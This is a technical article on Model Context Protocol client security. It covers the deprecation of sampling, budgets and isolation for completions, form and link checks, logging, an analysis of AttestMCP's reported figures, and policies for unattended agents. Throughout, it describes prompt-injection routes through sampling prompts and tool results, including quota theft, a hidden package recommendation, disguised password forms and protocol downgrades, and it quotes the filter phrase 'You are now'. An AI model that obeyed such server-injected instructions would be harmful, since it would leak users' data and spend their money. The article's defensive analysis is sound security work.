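In SEP-2577, an April 2026 proposal to deprecate sampling, roots and logging, Van Gent argued that these three features had the weakest adoption relative to their complexity. That assessment came out of a meeting of the protocol's core contributors. Every optional feature makes the specification harder to learn and gives library developers more to maintain.

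Few clients had adopted sampling, even though it had existed since November 2024. Servers could ignore roots, and a tool could take a folder as an input instead. Van Gent pointed to established logging tools outside the protocol.

The official list has 17 clients with sampling and 16 with elicitation, so low adoption alone can't explain why the project kept elicitation but not sampling. Elicitation is newer, though, and more of the larger clients support it. A server can also replace sampling by calling a model provider itself, but it has no equally simple way to ask the user a question inside the client.

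Despite low adoption, demand for sampling from users and server developers may have been high while client developers put off the difficult work. Kirschner and colleagues described it as perhaps the most upvoted MCP capability when they added it to VS Code.

Van Gent considered turning the three features into optional extensions. But a library must treat an extension as absent unless somebody provides it, and adding that behaviour to existing code for several protocol versions would have been complex and prone to errors. Removing the features immediately would have disrupted the people still using them.

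Security was a supporting argument in the proposal. Van Gent called sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features because it gives servers a way to attempt prompt injection and data theft. Removing roots would stop servers from learning about the user's folders. The proposal contains no measurements, but its security argument is consistent with the earlier demonstrations of quota theft. The argument is strongest for clients such as goose that give servers automatic access to the model.

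### What direct calls would cost

The Model Context Protocol's first sampling rules listed two advantages: the client kept control over access to the model, and the server needed no API key. The replacement for sampling gives up both. *MCP 2026-07-28*, a commentary on the revision by the consultancy noze, calls the deprecation of sampling the heaviest of the three and the least visible in the changelog.

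If a server that summarises meeting minutes uses sampling, the client can see the prompt and choose the model, so a company could make sure that the minutes go only to a provider it has approved. If the server calls a provider directly, the client sees the tool call and the finished summary, but not where the server sent the minutes or what else it sent with them.

The loss is greater for people who run models on their own computers. The official list includes oterm, a client for Ollama, which runs models locally. With sampling, oterm and a local server could summarise the minutes without sending them over the internet, but a server that switched to a commercial provider would have to send them to that provider.

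These advantages depend on an honest server. Sampling let honest servers avoid involving another company, but it never stopped a malicious one from forwarding the minutes anywhere it liked, since the user's client had already sent them in the tool call.

If the operator pays for direct model calls, a hostile server can no longer spend the user's quota. But the developer of a free, locally installed server may ask each user to supply an API key instead. The server could then use that key at any time, without waiting for a tool call or sending the prompts through the client. The user might be worse off than with a client that reviewed and limited sampling requests, although a spending limit on the key would cap the losses.

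Van Gent's proposal concludes that deprecation introduces no new security concerns. This is true of the deprecation notice, which changes no messages, but the recommended replacement does introduce new concerns, which the proposal doesn't discuss. Removal is probably still an improvement for users whose clients approve sampling automatically, but users whose clients show every prompt would lose more.

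### How long the old behaviour will last

During the deprecation period, Van Gent requires clients and servers that encounter these features to keep handling them correctly. Even new software may add them if it has to work with older clients or servers.

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the Python library, the deprecated functions still work on any connection that uses revision 2025-11-25 or earlier, and a developer can set a client to a "legacy" mode that reproduces the earlier behaviour exactly. The library prints a warning the first time the code uses each deprecated function. The warning is for developers, and a user whose model is answering a server's prompt may never see it.

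When the API company Zuplo compared 22 products, only two, a testing tool and the Python library, listed support for the new revision, 2026-07-28. Eight listed an older revision. The other twelve listed none, so some of them may have supported the new one. Zuplo advised server developers to prefer the new revision but continue to accept the old opening handshake.

Client developers are also under pressure to support older revisions, since many servers still use them. A malicious server operator can exploit this by offering only an older revision. If the client accepts it, the server can again send sampling prompts and forms as separate messages, and the new limits on when it may send them no longer apply. The client can prevent this by refusing old revisions, which would make it incompatible with many legitimate servers, or by enforcing the limits itself, as VS Code does for elicitation.

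Under the Model Context Protocol's register of deprecated features, the revision planned for September 2027 is the first that could remove sampling. But sampling would remain supported in the March 2027 revision until at least March 2028 if, as Van Gent assumed, the project supports each revision for a year after its release.

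## How should a client handle what servers send it?

Under revision 2026-07-28, new clients should not implement sampling. Clients that support elicitation or already support sampling need to decide how far each server may use these features. The table lists those decisions in order.

| Decision | Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which features does this server get? | Feature switches | Attacks through any feature that is off | Hostile tool results |
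| 2. Did the user cause this request? | Matching requests to calls | Forms and prompts out of nowhere | A server that waits for a tool call |
| 3. What may a completion see and use? | Isolated completions without tools | Theft of the conversation or of other servers' data | Quota theft |
| | Token and rate limits | Large-scale quota theft | A short hostile instruction |
| 4. What does the user see? | Source labels | A server's question that looks like the application's own | A believable question from a trusted server |
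| | Domain display | A familiar name placed before the real domain | A lookalike domain |
| 5. What may return to the server? | Review and pattern filters | Recognisable secrets and known attack phrases | The same content in other words |
| 6. What goes into the log? | A full record | Nothing at the time, but it can expose an attack later | Harm already done |

### Features for one server

Suppose a developer installs a code-review server. It uses sampling to write its reviews, and it sometimes has to ask which version of the code to compare. The client can declare only those two features with each tool call:

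```json
{
  "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
      "sampling": {},
      "elicitation": { "form": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

With an empty `sampling` entry, the client offers only plain completions. The Model Context Protocol sampling rules require it to add `tools` or `context` to offer more. Its `elicitation` entry covers forms but not links. The client leaves out roots because the developer can enter the project folder in the server's settings, which the Model Context Protocol register of deprecated features lists as a replacement.

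If the server requests anything else, the client can refuse without asking the user. These settings don't limit what a server on the developer's own machine can read. The Model Context Protocol security guide recommends that clients run such servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges.

### Who caused the request?

The Model Context Protocol now forbids servers from starting requests, so a client can discard any request that arrives outside a result. On connections that use an older version of the protocol, the client can refuse any request that arrives while it has no call open to that server.

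The client should also check whether the user or an automatic process started the call, since a server can respond to an automatic reread of a document with a form for the user to fill in. The client now declares its capabilities with every request, so it can declare none for automatic calls and include them only for calls from the user's turn. A server that follows the protocol then won't ask for input during an automatic call, and the client can refuse any such request that still arrives.

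A single result may contain several requests. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, gives the example of a server that requests a user's confirmation and a completion together. The client should decide on each separately, since a user who approves the confirmation form hasn't agreed to pay for the completion. But refusing only the completion will often end the whole tool call. The protocol requires the client to prepare the requested inputs before it retries, and sampling has no equivalent of the "decline" answer that a client can give to a form.

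### What a completion may see

A completion is safest when the client gives the model only the server's own messages, with no tools, conversation history or results from other servers. The client should also leave out its own system prompt and any saved notes about the user, because the server could ask the model to repeat them. The completion then can't reveal private information that the server didn't already have, except the model's name.

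Some legitimate servers will work less well without tools, because they need the model to look things up before it answers. A client can allow tools run by the requesting server while still excluding those from every other server.

Isolation protects the information that goes into a completion, but it doesn't protect the conversation that later receives the tool result. Unit 42's pirate instruction would still have worked with isolation, because the server supplied it.

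### A daily budget

Suppose the client allows the code-review server 20 completions a day, each with at most 4,000 output tokens. The most it can take is:

20 × 4,000 = 80,000 output tokens a day

At the Claude Fable 5.2 price given earlier, that is worth $3.20. Input needs its own limit, because 20 prompts of 200,000 tokens each would add 4 million input tokens, or $32. A limit of 10,000 input tokens per prompt would cap the input cost at $1.60 and the total daily loss at $4.80.

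The limits still allow theft on a smaller scale. Unit 42's hidden story took roughly 1,300 tokens, so it could fit beside a normal review in every completion. Twenty such stories a day would cost the user about $1.04. Across 1,000 users, the full output budget would be worth $3,200 a day to the operator.

Hijacking requires few tokens. An instruction to recommend a particular software package might take 30, less than 1% of one completion. Lowering the token budget would cut off legitimate reviews long before it blocked that instruction.

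The client has to apply the limit carefully:

- It should count by the server entry in the user's settings. A count that started again with each connection would let the server reset its budget by reconnecting.
- It should reserve tokens before a completion starts. Otherwise, a result containing 100 sampling requests could pass the check 100 times before the client had counted any of them.
- It should set the budget for the job. A limit of 4,000 tokens would make Jo's honest website server useless.

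Unit 42 similarly recommends token limits that depend on the type of operation.

### What the user sees

The client should show each request with the name the user gave the server and the tool call that led to the request. Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) describes a similar display for agents built on its platform. The user sees the server, the reason for the request, and a form to submit or a link to open, and can also decline or cancel.

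However, the server writes the reason. A client can make it clearer who is saying what by separating the facts it knows, such as the server's name and the link's domain, from the server's claims. This helps when a form is designed to look like part of the application, but not when the user trusts the server and has no reason to doubt the question.

The AI agent OpenClaw has stricter rules for links than the protocol does. It shows the address as plain text and never opens or fetches it. It accepts only HTTP and HTTPS addresses of up to 2,048 characters, and rejects those that contain login details, control characters or invisible characters. If an address fails these checks, OpenClaw explains the problem and declines the request.

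These rules would block the `javascript:` attack described earlier. They would accept `rnailbox.example`, because it is a valid address that only looks like another one. They would also accept unencrypted HTTP, which a stricter client could refuse outside development.

A client that opens links shouldn't pass them to a command shell, which might run part of the address as a command. The security guide forbids this for sign-in links, and the same precaution makes sense for links sent through elicitation.

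The client also needs to control text that a server supplies for the model. It can keep a prompt template in the input box until the user sends it. It can show server instructions to the user before passing them to the model, or omit them.

Tool descriptions need a further check because they can change after the user has approved them. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, describes software that sits between agents and servers and stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and inputs. If either changes, the software raises a critical alert. A client could withhold the changed tool until the user approves it. Checking for changes would miss a description that was hostile from the start.

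### Filters and returned text

The client can show a completion to the user and scan it before returning it to the server. A filter might recognise an API key by its usual format but miss the same key if the model writes it backwards. An isolated completion contains little for the filter to catch, because the client hasn't added any secrets.

Unit 42 also recommends scanning the server's prompts for invisible characters, encoded text and role-play phrases such as "You are now". It recommends checking completions for instructions about future requests and removing phrases that resemble instructions.

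These filters may catch a careless attacker, but they would miss a plain request for a short story, which contains none of the suspicious patterns. They can also flag legitimate material. Sampling requests carry images as Base64, one of the encodings on Unit 42's list, so the client would have to exempt image data. A code review might also quote a hostile comment to warn the developer. Removing the quotation would make the review less useful, so a warning is often better than automatic removal.

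Microsoft's draft shows how a general filter can miss server requests. Its gateway inspects tool calls and tool responses. It could scan a sampling request under the current protocol revision, where the request arrives inside a response, but older revisions send the request as a separate message, which neither check covers. The gateway's budget also counts tool calls, so on an older connection one call could lead to many completions and use only one unit of the budget.

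### What to record

A useful log records the server behind each sampling request, the tool call that led to it, the full prompt and completion, the tokens used and the decision to allow or refuse the request. The tool result can't replace the prompt and completion in the log, because the server can edit that result.

When a server sends a form, the client can log the questions and the user's decision without storing the answers. If the user typed a password into a disguised field, logging the answers would create a second copy that an attacker could steal.

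The user or an administrator also has to look at the log. A simple alert could flag use that doesn't fit a server's job, such as a code summariser suddenly producing three times as much text as usual.

### Would signed messages help?

A client can apply all these controls on its own. Maloyan and Namiot also proposed AttestMCP, a change to the protocol. An authority, such as the company behind an AI application, would give each server a signed certificate listing the features it may use. Every message would carry a code that lets the client check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. The client would reject repeated messages and those more than 30 seconds old.

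AttestMCP would also label sampling requests with the server they came from and require the user's consent before data passed from one server to another. Maloyan and Namiot report that it adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client has stored the result of the certificate check. They added AttestMCP to their test client and repeated their attacks.

| Where the attack enters | Without AttestMCP | With AttestMCP |
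|---|---|---|
| A resource | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| A tool result | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server, aimed at another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| A sampling prompt | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall, as reported | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The 8.7% figure probably doesn't describe AttestMCP's normal setting. In a separate comparison, the paper gives exactly that rate for a total ban on data passing between servers:

| Rule for data between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
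|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User's consent, the AttestMCP default | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Total ban | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The other parts of AttestMCP could have reduced 31.7% to 8.7%, but the exact match between the two results would then be a striking coincidence. More likely, the first table uses the total ban. If so, about 31.7% of cross-server attacks should succeed under the default, and reaching 8.7% would mean many more failed tasks. Using 31.7% would raise the simple average of the four AttestMCP rates from about 13% to 19%.

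The reported overall figures, 52.8% without AttestMCP and 12.4% with it, can't both come from the same mix of the four attacks. Any mix that averages 52.8% without AttestMCP must average at least 13.8% with it.

The fall in sampling attacks is also hard to interpret. Maloyan and Namiot attribute it partly to origin labels, but don't say whether their client used the labels to block prompts, warn a user or instruct the model. A client already knows which connection a request came from, so it can label the request without AttestMCP. Maloyan and Namiot accept this and argue that the protocol should require the label.

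A valid signature identifies the sender and shows that the message hasn't changed. Suppose the code-review server has a certificate that permits sampling, and its operator adds a line to a prompt telling the model to recommend a particular package. The server signs the whole prompt, so the client finds the signature valid and the model reads the operator's instruction unchanged.

The signature would help after somebody noticed the attack, because the client could then block the right server. The authority could also cancel the server's certificate, within four hours in an emergency under the proposal. But a commercial operator would only have to prove control of a domain to get a certificate, and an attacker can do that with a domain of their own.

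Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't stop an authorised server from sending malicious content. They didn't test it against attackers who tried to get around it, and they assumed that users would review every consent request carefully. They also tried a much simpler defence, a line in the system prompt telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%.

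### Three sets of advice

Unit 42's advice is specific to sampling, but two other guides cover the whole protocol. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Google, IBM and Anthropic, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* in January 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises on the security of government systems, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* in May 2026.

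| Subject | Unit 42 | Coalition for Secure AI | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Main subject | Names it as a route for prompt injection | Doesn't name it |
| Elicitation | Doesn't cover it | Treat requests as untrusted, but use them to confirm actions | Doesn't name it |
| Limits | Tokens by operation, and request rate | Message size; warns about inflated bills | Length and rate of output |
| Filters | Prompts and completions | Everything a server returns | Output from every tool and model |
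| Message signatures | Doesn't cover them | Suggests them for tools and resources | Recommends them, with expiry times |
| Logs | Flag unusual use | Tools, inputs and prompts | Exact inputs, identities and, where feasible, fingerprints of outputs |

The NSA warns that the protocol reverses the usual pattern in which clients send requests and servers respond. But its advice is general and doesn't mention sampling or elicitation, so client developers have to work out how to apply it. For example, the advice to place components in separate trust zones supports keeping a completion requested by a server separate from the main conversation.

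The Coalition for Secure AI says that a client should distrust the elicitation requests it receives, but that an honest server can use an elicitation form to confirm a risky action when the host's own confirmation is off. This works only if the client shows the form to a person. A malicious server would not send the form, so the host still needs its own confirmation for risky tools.

The Coalition also warns against relying on the user alone, because people who see frequent security prompts start approving them without reading them. This is a reason to prefer controls that don't need the user's approval, such as isolated completions and fixed budgets.

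None of the three guides reports a test of its advice against sampling or elicitation attacks. Unit 42 promises in its summary to evaluate defences, but the article only describes them. Unit 42 could have repeated its three demonstrations with the filters and limits switched on. The NSA cites Maloyan and Namiot on weak session security, but gives no measurements for the signatures it recommends. The advice in all three guides also predates revision 2026-07-28, so it doesn't cover requests that arrive inside results.

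### Agents with no user present

When an agent checks code overnight, nobody is there to read a form or review a prompt. The table gives a cautious policy for such an agent, based on the protocol's rules and the attacks described earlier.

| Server's request | What the client should do |
|---|---|
| Open a link | Decline; connect accounts before the run |
| Enter a password or API key in a form | Decline, as it should when a user is present |
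| Confirm a deletion or payment | Decline unless the user approved that exact action beforehand |
| Supply a routine value, such as a region | Use a value from the user's settings, not the server's default |
| Run a completion | Refuse unless the user has approved the server and a budget; keep the completion isolated |
| List folders | Return only folders the user chose for this run |

Ideally, the client stops declaring a feature when the user leaves. An honest server can then detect from the start that the feature is unavailable, and may be able to use another method. If the client declares the feature but later refuses a request, the server may already be partway through the task.

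When a form arrives, "decline" is a better answer than "cancel" because the server may ask again after a "cancel". The Model Context Protocol elicitation rules require servers to handle both.

Codex silently declines every elicitation when its approval policy is "never", a common setting for automated runs, according to Vaughan's *MCP Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026). In an earlier post, *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026), Vaughan calls this the safe default but notes that it blocks servers that depend on user input.

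Other software can answer in the user's place. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists *hooks*, the user's own code that runs at set moments, for both elicitation requests and their answers. Commenting on that documentation in *Claude Code Digest*, pricci1 (2026) suggests using a hook to read a server's form, fetch the requested credentials from a password manager and submit them without showing the user anything.

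Using a hook to fill in credentials automatically would be dangerous. Servers must not request credentials in forms, so the hook would give them to servers that break this rule, and a malicious server could collect passwords overnight. A safer hook would answer only named, harmless fields from named servers. The same commentary also suggests using a hook to check or block answers before the client sends them.

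A second model could also review requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that replaces manual approval when Codex needs to go beyond its sandbox. A similar reviewer could flag a code summariser's request for a story as unnecessary. But it would also read text written by the attacker, so prompt injection might work on it too.

Some tasks fail when a client refuses sampling or elicitation, although there appears to be no published count of how many. Maloyan and Namiot's test of data passing between servers gives a rough idea. Agents completed 87.4% of tasks when a user was available to consent and 61.8% under a total ban, which is what a consent rule becomes when nobody is available. That is about 26 more failures per 100 tasks. Refusing sampling or elicitation could cause more or fewer failures, depending on how many tasks need them.

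The user can recover some of those tasks by approving specific transfers in advance. In Maloyan and Namiot's example, an agent reads a settings file through one server and then queries a database through another. The user could allow that transfer and still block the rest.

The client can also leave a task waiting for the user instead of refusing. As the Agentic AI Foundation points out, the current revision no longer needs the connection to stay open while a person decides. However, the server's `requestState` may expire after ten minutes, in which case a user who answered the next morning would have to let the agent start the call again.
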